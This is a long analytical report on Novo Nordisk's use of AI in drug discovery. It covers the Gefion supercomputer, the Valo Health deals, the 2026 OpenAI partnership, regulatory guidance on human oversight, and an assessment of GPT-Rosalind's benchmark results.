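Novo Nordisk does not own the Gefion supercomputer and did not pay for its construction. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Denmark’s first AI supercomputer is now operational*, the foundation committed about 600 million kroner towards the initial costs. The state's Export and Investment Fund contributed 100 million kroner and holds 15% of the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), the company that owns and runs the machine. The drugmaker is still indirectly linked to Gefion, because the foundation controls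 the drugmaker and receives part of its profits. GZERO Media's *How Ozempic is funding an AI supercomputer* describes the foundation as one of the biggest beneficiaries of semaglutide's success.

Gefion is open to other users. DCAI chose six projects for the pilot phase from more than 50 proposals, including a model of genetic data at the University of Copenhagen and a weather-forecasting project at the Danish Meteorological Institute. Novo Nordisk became a customer in June 2025 under a multi-year agreement. Fierce Biotech's *'The opportunities are immense'* notes that the announcement included no information on whether the company would pay for access.

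Lars Fogh Iversen, a senior vice president at Novo Nordisk, said the company would use the Gefion supercomputer for protein engineering and for models of biological processes. In protein engineering, researchers change a protein's building blocks to improve properties such as how long it lasts in the body. This suits Novo Nordisk, whose main products are insulin and semaglutide, a short protein-like chain. A model can score many more variants than a laboratory could make, so chemists only have to test the most promising. DCAI's chief executive says in the company's *Novo Nordisk selects Gefion AI Supercomputer to advance drug discovery* that this could take months off development. Iversen was more careful, saying, "We are still learning."

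Novo Nordisk announced a research agreement with Nvidia at the same time. Nvidia makes Gefion's chips and also develops software for biology, including BioNeMo, a set of tools for building and running models of proteins and other molecules. *Nvidia, Novo Nordisk partner on AI-powered drug discovery* lists three kinds of models the companies planned to build: models that predict how individual cells respond to a drug candidate, models that design molecules with the properties a medicine needs, and language models that use Novo Nordisk's scientific literature to find links between genes, proteins and diseases.

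The third of these overlaps most with what OpenAI offers, since it involves reading papers and connecting findings. The first two need specialised models trained on experimental data. A model of cell responses, for example, has to learn from measurements of cells before and after treatment. In early 2026, Novo Nordisk joined Ligand-AI, an EU-funded European project that should provide some data of another kind, though competitors will be able to use it too. The project aims to measure how small molecules bind to thousands of proteins and to publish the results, Computer Weekly reports.

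The Nvidia agreement also includes Omniverse, software for building accurate simulations of physical environments. Fierce Biotech connects all this to a reorganisation of Novo Nordisk's early research. Marcus Schindler, then chief scientific officer, said in March 2025 that the company reorganised partly to bring data and AI into everything it did. The Gefion and Nvidia announcements both described plans, and neither named a target or drug candidate from the work.

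### The deals with Valo Health

Novo Nordisk also paid an outside company to find drugs with AI. Valo Health, a biotech company near Boston, looks for targets in patients' genetic data and long-term medical records. It then tests the targets on lab-grown human tissue and uses AI to design small molecules against them. Human data matter because drugs that work in mice often fail in people. If Valo's approach works, it could improve the choice of targets, an area where earlier AI companies seem to have had no advantage in Phase 2 trials.

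Novo Nordisk's first deal with Valo, in September 2023, covered up to 11 drug programmes, mainly for heart disease. Novo Nordisk also licensed three programmes that Valo had begun but not yet tested in humans. The companies expanded the deal in January 2025 to include obesity and type 2 diabetes. The terms below come from the companies' announcements (Novo Nordisk, 2023; Novo Nordisk, 2025).

| | September 2023 | January 2025 |
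|---|---|---|
| Upfront and near-term payments | $60 million | $190 million |
| Further milestone payments | Up to $2.7 billion | About $4.6 billion |
| Maximum number of programmes | 11 | 20 |

Valo also receives research funding and would earn royalties on any drugs that reach the market. The $190 million includes an upfront payment, an investment in Valo's shares and a milestone payment that Valo had yet to earn, although the trade publication GEN described the whole sum as an upfront payment.

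Novo Nordisk will probably never pay most of the $4.6 billion. Companies make milestone payments only when a programme reaches an agreed point, such as the start of a trial or an approval, and most programmes fail before the later milestones. At Paul and colleagues' success rates, 20 projects that start from a target would produce about seven drugs for human trials and, on average, less than one medicine. The near-term payments, which more than tripled after 16 months, better show what Novo Nordisk was willing to risk.

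By then, the companies had identified several new targets and were working on multiple small-molecule programmes, all still preclinical. They didn't name the targets, and Valo told MedCity News (2025) that it was not disclosing pipeline details. A week before the expansion, Valo had announced that OPL-0401, one of the most advanced drugs in its own pipeline, had failed in a trial for the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. Valo had licensed that molecule from another company, so the failure is not evidence about drugs its AI designed.

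Novo Nordisk presumably saw unpublished results before it agreed to pay more, which is a mildly good sign. But at the usual pace, a project that started from a target in September 2023 would not enter human trials until early 2029. The three programmes that Novo Nordisk licensed at the outset were further along, so they should reach patients first, if any do.

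## The agreement of 14 April 2026: what was announced and what was not

Novo Nordisk announced its agreement with OpenAI in a short press release on 14 April 2026, calling it a strategic partnership that would put the company "at the forefront of AI transformation in healthcare" (Novo Nordisk, 2026). The agreement covers nearly everything Novo Nordisk does and names no drug, unlike its deals with Valo Health, under which it pays for progress towards particular drugs. Neither Novo Nordisk nor OpenAI has published the contract, so the release and a few interviews are the main evidence of what they agreed.

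### What Novo Nordisk announced

In research, Novo Nordisk wants to use OpenAI's models to analyse complex datasets, identify promising drug candidates and shorten the time from research to patient. It named no dataset, target or candidate. Identifying a candidate could mean using a language model to rank compounds that chemists have already tested, or to run a specialised program that designs new ones. The release doesn't make clear which the company meant.

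Doustdar gave slightly more detail in an interview with Bloomberg, saying he wanted to find drug targets faster, design better clinical trials and learn more from the company's own data (Kresge, 2026, *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs*). Better targets would help most, given how many drugs fail in Phase 2, but they would also take the longest to prove. On Paul and colleagues' timeline, a project that started in April 2026 would finish Phase 2 in late 2035. Better trial design could bring benefits much sooner, and the company already has records of past trials to work with.

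Some coverage went further than the release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Novo Nordisk to accelerate drug discovery and delivery* (2026) described OpenAI's agents at work throughout the company. It also described simulated experiments that would predict how well a drug works before anyone makes a sample. Novo Nordisk mentioned neither in its announcement, and SiliconANGLE didn't attribute either claim to anyone at the two companies.

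Outside research, Novo Nordisk plans to use the models in manufacturing, supply chain, distribution and "corporate operations", which presumably means office functions such as finance. DHInsights' *Novo Nordisk’s OpenAI deal reaches far beyond drug discovery* (2026) suggests that these uses may prove to be the most concrete part of the agreement. A company can connect a model to its own software through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model could then supply demand forecasts or production schedules directly to the systems that run a factory.

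This is DHInsights' idea of how the arrangement might work, and Novo Nordisk has not announced any such system. Forecasting demand is mostly a numerical problem, and companies have older statistical tools for it. A language model would probably help more by writing the code for a forecast or collecting what sales staff are hearing from doctors. Leaders would still have to act on the warnings, which Novo Nordisk's leaders did not do before the Wegovy launch.

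The company said it would start with pilots in research and development, manufacturing and commercial operations, and reach full integration by the end of 2026. SiliconANGLE presented full integration as conditional on the pilots' success, but Novo Nordisk gave the date without any condition. It didn't say how many pilots it would run or what would count as full integration. The term could mean giving every employee access to OpenAI's models, which is feasible in eight months. Building the models into every important process would take much longer, judging by how gradually NovoScribe spread.

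OpenAI also agreed to help train Novo Nordisk's staff. The release contains little about safeguards beyond an assurance that the partnership has "strict data protection, governance and human oversight". It doesn't explain who would check the models' output or which decisions would stay with people.

### The terms the companies did not disclose

Novo Nordisk did not disclose the price, as Kresge and Reuters' *Wegovy-maker Novo Nordisk partners with OpenAI to speed drug development* (2026) both noted. It also didn't disclose how long the agreement lasts, whether it is exclusive, who owns the results, whether OpenAI may train its models on the company's data, or how the two sides will judge success. Buntz (2026), in *After 9,000 announced job cuts, Novo Nordisk taps OpenAI*, called the release "thin on specifics". He found Doustdar's video about the deal no more specific, since it covered drug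 discovery, clinical development and delivery to patients without naming a workflow in any of them.

Drug companies seldom publish the terms of their software contracts, and this contract may well settle all of these points. The missing price doesn't reveal much about the size of the deal, because a contract worth 300 million kroner a year would be about 0.1% of Novo Nordisk's 2025 sales, too little for most investors to care about.

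Each company is evidently free to work with the other's competitors, though the contract could still give Novo Nordisk sole use of a particular tool. OpenAI already had agreements with Sanofi, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and Eli Lilly, according to *Novo Nordisk and OpenAI forge alliance to drive speedy drug development* (Kartal Allen, 2026). Five months after the OpenAI announcement, Novo Nordisk agreed to work with Anthropic on drug discovery as well.

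OpenAI's work with Eli Lilly makes the terms on data more important. Novo Nordisk's unpublished trial results and records of failed compounds are among its few assets that a competitor can't buy. If OpenAI trained its general models on them, other customers might benefit. The promise of strict data protection may rule this out, but the release contains no explicit commitment on training. The contract also has to determine whether OpenAI has any claim on a drug developed from a molecule that a model proposed.

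Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for the lack of a measure of success. Novo Nordisk could have published a target for, say, the number of months between a trial's last patient visit and the application for approval without revealing anything sensitive. Dawber gave the company's historical figure for that interval at a public event the following month. Without a target, the company can describe almost any amount of use at the end of 2026 as full integration.

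By June 2026 Novo Nordisk still hadn't named a research programme or disease area for the work, according to DHInsights. The April release also doesn't identify the models, though two days later OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind and named Novo Nordisk among its early users.

### Buying models and buying discoveries

In a discovery deal like the one with Valo, most of the price depends on milestones. For example, Kartal Allen puts the value of Eli Lilly's deal with Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, at $2.75 billion. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site citing the trade publication BioPharma Dive, reports an upfront payment of $115 million, about 4% of the total. Novo Nordisk's expanded deal with Valo has similar proportions.

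If the Insilico deal produces no drug, Eli Lilly loses the upfront payment and whatever it spent on development, and Insilico misses out on most of the $2.75 billion. Both companies therefore need the drugs to advance, but their interests aren't perfectly aligned. A company that earns a payment when a trial starts has a reason to recommend starting it even if the drug looks weak, so the drugmaker needs its own scientists to judge the data.

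OpenAI normally sells access to its models by subscription or by the amount of text they process. If Novo Nordisk pays in the same way, OpenAI will earn money whether or not a drug results. It would also gain from heavy use and from having a famous customer to attract other drugmakers. Novo Nordisk would bear the risk that the research produces no drug, but it would keep any savings from using the models in its offices and factories. It would also keep the profits from a successful drug, whereas under its deal with Valo it would owe milestone payments and royalties. The undisclosed terms could instead give OpenAI a share of future drugs, but neither company has mentioned one.

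Novo Nordisk is probably risking less money on this arrangement than on its work with Valo. It doesn't have to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to an outside company's choice of targets, and it can switch to a better model if its contract allows. But a language model doesn't come with laboratories, tissue samples or a team of chemists who have worked on the problem for years. Novo Nordisk's own scientists have to choose the questions and test the answers, so the quality of the research depends on them much more than it does with Valo.

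The two kinds of deal also leave different evidence. A milestone payment shows that a programme reached a specified point, and companies often announce it. When thousands of employees use a general model for part of their work, outsiders may never learn whether it contributed to a drug. If the model summarised the papers that led a scientist to an idea, even that scientist may struggle to say whether it contributed.

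### How the press and investors read the agreement

Reuters and Bloomberg both explained the deal as a response to Novo Nordisk's loss of market share to Eli Lilly. Reuters wrote that Novo Nordisk was looking for new ways to regain ground and noted that Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill had won US approval that month. Kresge wrote that Novo Nordisk was trying to get faster at everything from drug development to production planning. This is a fair reading of what Doustdar wanted, but most of the work AI might speed up in the near term, such as preparing documents and planning, wouldn't give Novo Nordisk a drug that beats tirzepatide.

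Neither article quoted a financial analyst on the deal. XTB's *Novo Nordisk announces a strategic partnership with OpenAI* (2026), a brokerage note, mostly repeated the companies' own aims.

Novo Nordisk's US-listed shares were up 2.8% after the market opened, according to *Novo Nordisk is partnering with OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026). *Novo Nordisk Stock Pops 3% After Announcing AI Partnership With OpenAI* (Raghunath, 2026) put the rise for the day at nearly 3.5%, to about $39. The rise added roughly $5 billion to $6 billion to the company's market value, though nobody can establish from one day's trading that all of it was due to the announcement. Investors had reacted far more strongly to the first CagriSema results, and at $39 the shares were below half of their high for the previous 12 months.

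### Jobs and training

The job cuts of September 2025 raised the question of whether AI would lead to more. "The aim here is not replacing our scientists. It's about supercharging them," Doustdar told Reuters. He said the partnership wasn't meant to reduce the current workforce, but he expected it to slow future hiring, because the company would need fewer new employees if existing ones worked faster. He told Kresge that the same would apply to many employees outside research, and compared the change to the move from fax to e-mail. The company still used fax machines when he joined.

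Slower hiring will be hard to trace to AI. In August 2025, Novo Nordisk froze hiring in areas it didn't consider critical to the business, according to Buntz. The day after the OpenAI announcement, he counted 342 vacancies on the company's website, equal to about 0.5% of its workforce. Of these, 111 were in sales, and 96 were in China, mostly for sales representatives. Openings were already few, so a further slowdown could easily come from the freeze, the falling sales forecast or the September restructuring.

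Novo Nordisk gave its headcount as about 68,800 in the April release and about 66,000 in *Highlights to be presented at Novo’s Capital Markets Day 2026*, dated 21 September, a drop of about 2,800 people, or 4%, in five months. Neither release gives a reason for the change. DHInsights reported that by June the company had not linked its 2025 job cuts to its AI strategy.

The training is meant to raise what the release calls AI literacy, roughly the ability to use AI tools well in everyday work. Novo Nordisk didn't say how many people OpenAI would train, in what or for how long. A Novo Nordisk spokesperson told Bloomberg that employees already had a custom version of ChatGPT and that the new partnership went beyond it.

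Buntz also cites a 2023 account by AWS in which more than 25,000 Novo Nordisk employees had built chatbots for over 2,500 purposes. One general-purpose chatbot handled more than 26,000 prompts a month, or about one for each of those employees. Some must have used it much more and many not at all, so there was room for training to increase use.

DHInsights offers Moderna, the American vaccine maker, as an example of what to expect. More than 80% of Moderna's employees adopted an internal assistant based on OpenAI's models, and staff built over 750 specialised assistants in about two months. One of these, still a pilot, checks doses in clinical trials. These figures show that employees will take up such tools quickly, but not how much time the tools saved or whether trials improved. Novo Nordisk could report similar figures at the end of 2026 without having developed a medicine any faster.

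### What regulators mean by human oversight

pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk partners OpenAI on R&D "transformation"* reports that Doustdar promised on LinkedIn to use AI responsibly, transparently and with patient safety at the centre. How much human oversight the company needs depends on the task. If a model suggests a bad target, the company wastes laboratory time, but if the model misreads a trial's safety data, patients may get hurt. Regulators in the United States and the EU have published three documents that deal with this, none of which was a binding rule by late 2026.

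| Document | What it covers | Treatment of language models | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | AI output that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality | Allowed, with checks that depend on the risk | Still a draft on 18 October 2026 |
| FDA and EMA principles, January 2026 | AI that produces or analyses evidence, from laboratory studies to manufacturing | No separate rule | Published, not binding |
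| EU draft Annex 22, July 2025 | AI in drug manufacturing | Excluded from critical uses | Still a draft on 17 November 2026 |

In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, the FDA asks a company to show that a model is credible for its context of use, meaning its specific role in answering a specific question. A model is credible if trust in its output for that purpose is justified. The company first defines the question and the model's role. It then assesses the risk, which depends partly on how much the output influences the decision, and tests the model accordingly. In the last of seven steps, it decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

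In this framework, how much proof a model needs depends partly on human oversight. If Novo Nordisk used a model to sort reports of side effects and two doctors also read every report, the model would have little influence, and the company could justify lighter testing. If nobody read the reports the model screened out, the company would need much stronger evidence that the model rarely misses a serious one.

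*AI in drug development* (Craven, 2025) explains that the framework applies when AI produces information that supports a regulatory decision about a product. It expressly excludes drug discovery, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, so the most ambitious part of the OpenAI agreement falls outside it. The exclusion is reasonable because a compound proposed by a model must still go through the same animal studies and trials as any other. The guidance is nonbinding, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) still listed it as a draft in its October update.

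The FDA and its EU counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), released ten joint principles for using AI in drug development on 14 January 2026, three months before the OpenAI announcement. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) recommends that oversight be proportionate to the risk and that companies record where their data came from and how they processed it. It also recommends testing the whole system, including how people work with the AI. Testing how people work with the AI matters because a reviewer who trusts a model too much may approve its mistakes. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the principles are not formal guidance, though it expects them to shape later rules.

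Regulators can already enforce some human oversight of AI under older laws. On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write drug specifications and production records. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that the company had used these documents without adequate review by its quality unit, the department that has to approve them. The FDA relied on an existing manufacturing regulation and did not need a law specific to AI.

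Novo Nordisk had received a warning letter from the FDA in March. According to DHInsights, the FDA cited systemic failures in how the company collected, evaluated and reported safety problems with semaglutide, including serious cases that its procedures had wrongly screened out. The letter was unrelated to the OpenAI agreement, but it concerns work that a company might want a language model to do, and it shows that people in charge of a process can still miss important cases.

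### Language models in European drug factories

The EU's draft Annex 22 is the strictest of the three documents. It is a proposed addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which drugmakers must follow to sell medicines in the EU. It covers models that are static (they don't change during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Language models usually select each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Drapeau quotes the draft as stating that generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

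An application is critical if it affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Deciding whether to release a batch of semaglutide is clearly critical. The draft would allow language models for non-critical work if qualified staff confirm that the output is suitable. Novo Nordisk could probably use one to draft training material or summarise a supplier's documents, but not to approve a batch.

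Drapeau, a consultant who advises drugmakers on AI, argues that the draft's technical requirements would be hard to meet even without the exclusion. A company has to prove that its test cases were not in the model's training data, but it can't inspect what OpenAI trained the model on. It also has to control changes to the model, but a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can update it at any time. Test results from one month may not apply to the version in use the next. Novo Nordisk's contract could address this by fixing the model version or requiring notice of changes, but the companies haven't disclosed whether it does.

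The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau says most companies have never measured how many errors their staff make. Novo Nordisk would need that figure for its own staff to decide when people can stop checking its AI-drafted study reports.

Under the draft, a company that has tested a model less thoroughly also has to monitor the training and performance of the people who use it, and may have to review every output. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. This is a better test than asking whether they have completed a course in AI literacy. But careful review takes time, so a factory that has to check every output may save little by using the model.

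Drugmakers objected to the exclusion. At a conference in Copenhagen in April 2026, an EMA official said the agency had finished reviewing the comments and many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies, according to Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*. They wanted rules based on the risk of each use. EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July. The agency's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, shows that it was considering guardrails, meaning technical limits that prevent or catch a model's errors. The agency asked experts how much human oversight models with guardrails would still need, and whether some decisions are too critical to involve a model under any combination of guardrails and oversight.

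Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the exclusion may be dropped. This is plausible, but EMA has not said so. Its inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the publication date. The same minutes list a public consultation on AI in drug safety monitoring for the second quarter of 2027. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described the annex as a draft on 17 November.

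On that timetable, Novo Nordisk's deadline for full integration comes before the EU's final rules on AI in drug factories. The company can use OpenAI's models for scheduling, summaries and other low-risk work in the meantime. If it builds them into critical manufacturing decisions by the end of 2026, it risks having to remove them a few months later.

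## GPT-Rosalind, the OpenAI model that Novo Nordisk uses

The OpenAI models that Novo Nordisk uses include GPT-Rosalind, a series for life sciences research named after Rosalind Franklin, whose work helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page for customers, recommends the series mainly for early discovery and generating hypotheses. The series is meant for biologists who work at that stage and specialists who analyse biological data by computer. They presumably make up a small share of Novo Nordisk's staff, so most employees who use OpenAI's technology probably use its general models.

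### From a US preview to published prices

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 as a preview for approved business customers in the United States. The company was working with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, among others. Use during the preview did not count against a customer's paid allowance, CFOtech UK reported.

On 3 June, OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-Rosalind and opened the preview to eligible organisations in other countries (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*). It presented its work with Novo Nordisk as part of this expansion. The new version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 with extra training on life sciences data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

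The preview ended on 11 September, when OpenAI announced global availability, though organisations outside the United States had been eligible since June. OpenAI began charging on 5 October, at $5 per million input tokens (the text and data the model reads) and $25 per million output tokens (which include its intermediate reasoning as well as its answer).

A few days later a second name, gpt-rosalind-discovery, appeared on the price list at the same rates. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, discussed speculation that this was a new model for drug discovery. OpenAI's help page now describes Discovery as the lower of two access tiers. It offers the existing 5.5 model for everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. The higher tier, Research, is for more advanced biology, and an organisation needs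 a further review to move up to it.

The newest version, GPT-6 Rosalind, is available only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier. OpenAI first listed it at $15 for input and $75 for output, three times the price of the 5.5 model. It later cut the price to $10 and $50, the same as its general model GPT-6 Astra. In its published rates for large customers, OpenAI describes the lower price as a promotion that will last until at least 31 December 2026. Neither company has said which tier Novo Nordisk is in or whether its scientists can use the newest version.

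### What the companies say Novo Nordisk does with it

OpenAI said in June that Novo Nordisk was using "frontier AI capabilities" to analyse complex datasets, find useful patterns and test hypotheses faster. It wrote about GPT-Rosalind in the future tense, saying the model would help teams connect evidence from scientific papers, genes, gene activity, protein structures and experiments.

A Novo Nordisk researcher might, for example, notice that people with a rare gene variant weigh less than expected. To judge whether the gene's protein would make a good drug target, the researcher needs to know where in the body the gene is active, what the protein looks like and whether another company has already tried a drug against it. That information is spread across different databases and papers, and a model that searches all of them could save days of work.

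Mishal Patel, who leads AI and digital innovation in Novo Nordisk's research division, was more cautious than OpenAI. Patel welcomed the chance to "explore how GPT‑Rosalind can support more rigorous, practical approaches to drug discovery", but said models need trusted scientific data, validated tools and a place in researchers' daily work to be useful. Novo Nordisk seems to have still been trying the model out in June. Neither Patel nor OpenAI named a target, a disease or a result, or said how many scientists were using the model.

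It may take some work to give GPT-Rosalind access to Novo Nordisk's own data. According to OpenAI's help page, the model can use a customer's internal data for some tasks, but this isn't fully available from the start and may require custom software. GPT-Rosalind is also unavailable through Amazon Bedrock, which Novo Nordisk uses to run Claude for NovoScribe, so the company can't switch NovoScribe to GPT-Rosalind on Bedrock.

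The help page says that OpenAI does not train its models on enterprise customers' data by default, which the April press release leaves out. If Novo Nordisk's contract keeps that default, OpenAI won't use the company's unpublished trial results or data on failed compounds to train a model that Eli Lilly also uses.

### One research task, step by step

OpenAI's June announcement includes a demonstration with data from a liquid biopsy. In this test, a laboratory sequences DNA fragments that tumours release into the blood and looks for mutations, without removing any tumour tissue. The scientist in the demonstration wants to know which mutations might help in choosing a treatment.

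The scientist starts with records that a laboratory has already processed and asks GPT-Rosalind to explore them with a plug-in for sequencing data, which contains instructions and software for common analyses. GPT-Rosalind produces an interactive notebook with charts of the cancer types in the dataset and the genes mutated in the most samples. The notebook also highlights recurring mutations, mutations at very low levels and changes from one sample to the next. The low-level mutations need particular care because sequencing errors can look the same.

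The scientist takes an interest in one mutation in the notebook, KRAS G12C. KRAS is a protein that works as a switch for cell growth. In G12C, a cysteine replaces the glycine at position 12 in the protein's chain of amino acids, which tends to leave the switch on. The model then uses a second plug-in, which searches papers and databases, to gather research on KRAS as a drug target, the drugs that block it and how tumours become resistant to them.

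The scientist can check this material without leaving the program. One viewer shows position 12 in the protein's sequence, another aligns the sequence with those of related proteins, and a third displays the pocket where a drug binds. Finally, the model proposes several follow-up steps. The scientist decides which, if any, to take and can review every earlier step and file.

With large raw datasets, the scientist tells the model where the files are, and the model runs analysis software on them and reads the results rather than the files themselves. In another of OpenAI's demonstrations, which uses measurements of gene activity in single cells, the plug-in sets the quality thresholds that determine which cells to discard. A scientist would want to check these thresholds, because a poor one could remove the cells that respond to a drug. The plug-in also warns that a program for spotting two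 cells recorded as one is missing.

The KRAS example shows how the tools fit together, but it is an easy case. Researchers have studied G12C for years, and the FDA approved the first drug against it in 2021, so the model could find the right answer in the literature. Novo Nordisk hopes to find targets that its competitors have missed, where the published evidence is thin or contradictory. Cancer is also outside the company's main fields.

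### The three tests at the launch

In April OpenAI supported its claims for GPT-Rosalind with two public benchmarks and a test it ran with a biotech company. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, built the first benchmark, BixBench, with the company ScienceMachine. In BixBench, an agent receives biological data and a question, and has to carry out the analysis itself. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind performed best among models with published scores.

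LABBench2, the successor to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, covers 11 kinds of task, including finding papers, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and designing laboratory protocols. GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4, an OpenAI general model, on six of them. That is weak evidence of an overall advantage, because if the models were equally good and luck decided each comparison, GPT-Rosalind would win at least six half the time. The number of wins doesn't show how large each one was, however, and OpenAI reported a notable improvement on CloningQA, which involves designing the DNA and enzymes needed to insert a gene into another piece of DNA.

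OpenAI ran the third test with Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies. The model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work, and then write new ones. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 earlier scores by human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the human scores for prediction and around the 84th for writing new sequences.

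Counting only the best of ten submissions makes the model look better. The best of ten human scores picked at random would on average be around the 91st percentile, and would be above the 95th about 40% of the time. By that standard, the model's prediction result is good but unexceptional, and its new sequences were slightly worse than the best that ten experts would typically produce. This comparison is rough because ten attempts by one model are probably more alike than ten people's work, and because OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each expert had.

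### Four benchmarks from OpenAI

For the June version, OpenAI used four benchmarks it had designed with industry experts. It compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 on all four, so the results measure what the extra training in biology added.

LifeSciBench covers six areas of a researcher's work, including handling evidence, analysing data and communicating results, and outside experts judge the answers. MedChemBench tests the skills needed to turn a molecule into a useful drug. The model has to read chemical structures, predict potency and toxicity, choose between compounds and work out how to make them.

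GeneBench gives an agent a realistic dataset on genes or proteins, and the agent has to plan the analysis, check the data's quality, correct for problems and reach an answer that could inform a decision. LabWorkBench tests whether a model understands how a change to a laboratory procedure affects the outcome. It uses unpublished data from real experiments, so the model can't have seen the answers.

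Each score below is the share of tasks that a model got right on its first attempt. OpenAI reports the token counts in its system card and the advertised gains on its product page, *Rosalind*.

| Benchmark | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points | Change in output tokens | Advertised gain in "performance per token" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 | +3.3% | 4.42% |
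| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 | −7.2% | 18.0% |
| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 | −31.1% | 53.7% |
| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 | −5.3% | 19.6% |

The extra training helped most with laboratory work. On GeneBench, it added 1.2 percentage points. The system card doesn't include margins of error or task counts for these benchmarks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

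The advertised gains are much larger than the gains in accuracy because OpenAI divides each score by the number of tokens the model used. On GeneBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 21.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 20.4, a ratio of about 1.06. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used an average of 16,721 output tokens per task, while GPT-5.5 used 24,270, or about 1.45 times as many. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.537, which OpenAI advertises as an increase of 53.7%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the shorter outputs. GeneBench therefore has by far the largest advertised gain, although its accuracy improved the least.

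Shorter output saves very little money. At $25 per million tokens, GPT-Rosalind-5.5's output for one GeneBench task costs about 42 cents, and GPT-5.5's longer output would cost 61 cents at the same price. A scientist's time to check the analysis costs far more than the 19 cents saved, and the check has to be careful because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gets almost four out of five GeneBench tasks wrong at the first attempt. A few more points of accuracy would be worth much more to Novo Nordisk than a large saving in tokens.

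The prices also suggest that the model is a small expense for a company of Novo Nordisk's size. If 1,000 researchers each gave it ten tasks a day, 220 days a year, and each task needed as much output as a LabWorkBench task, the output would cost about $2.5 million a year. Input would add to that, though a large customer may get a discount. For comparison, Novo Nordisk's expanded deal with Valo Health involved upfront and near-term payments of $190 million.

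### Results from outside OpenAI

Two groups outside OpenAI have tested AI agents on drug discovery. *TxBench-PP*, a paper from the biology software company LatchBio, describes 100 tasks based on decisions researchers make about small molecules before human trials. It compares 16 combinations of a language model and the software that lets it use tools, with three attempts at each task. The models include GPT-5.5 but not GPT-Rosalind.

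In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Small-Molecule Preclinical Pharmacology*, accuracy varied by stage of work, from 27% for screening compounds and choosing which hits to pursue to 55% for analysing how cells or tissues respond to a drug. In most failures, the agent looked at the data and ran a plausible analysis but drew the wrong conclusion. Some agents misread the output of an experiment, while others relied on what the literature had led them to expect and gave too little weight to the data. The second mistake is especially worrying for a drugmaker, which pays for experiments to learn things that aren't in the literature.

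The other benchmark, DrugDiscoveryBench, comes from Scale Labs, part of the AI data company Scale AI, and Phylo, which makes AI agents for biologists. Pharmaceutical scientists and biomedical researchers wrote its 82 tasks, which range from identifying a target to searching patents. Scale AI found that agents had fairly good scientific knowledge but failed tasks because they made common-sense mistakes and could not stay coherent over long pieces of work. Changing only the software around the model raised some agents' scores by as much as 17 points.

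A 17-point gain is more than twice the largest improvement from GPT-Rosalind's special training on any of OpenAI's four benchmarks. The tests are different, and Phylo has a commercial interest in showing that the software matters. But the finding supports Patel's view that a model needs good tools and a place in researchers' daily work. OpenAI offers its two life sciences plug-ins to all users of Codex, its software for coding and research agents. Novo Nordisk could therefore get part of the benefit with a general model.

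### Newer general models

General models have improved quickly since June, and the case for a specialised one now looks weaker. On 20 November OpenAI released a public version of its MedChemBench benchmark alongside *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. The benchmark has 99 questions, drawn from 117 papers and patents and involving 761 different molecules, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Most questions describe a research project up to a certain point, including the target, the researchers' aim and the compounds they had already tried, and the model being tested has to work out what comes next.

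At the same high level of reasoning effort, the general model GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available points, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. These figures can't be compared with GPT-Rosalind's 27.5% in June, because that score is the share of tasks solved, while the public version gives partial credit. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol's lead of about 24 points over GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that progress in general models can matter more than extra training on biology. GPT-6.1 Sol also costs less than half as much per token as GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

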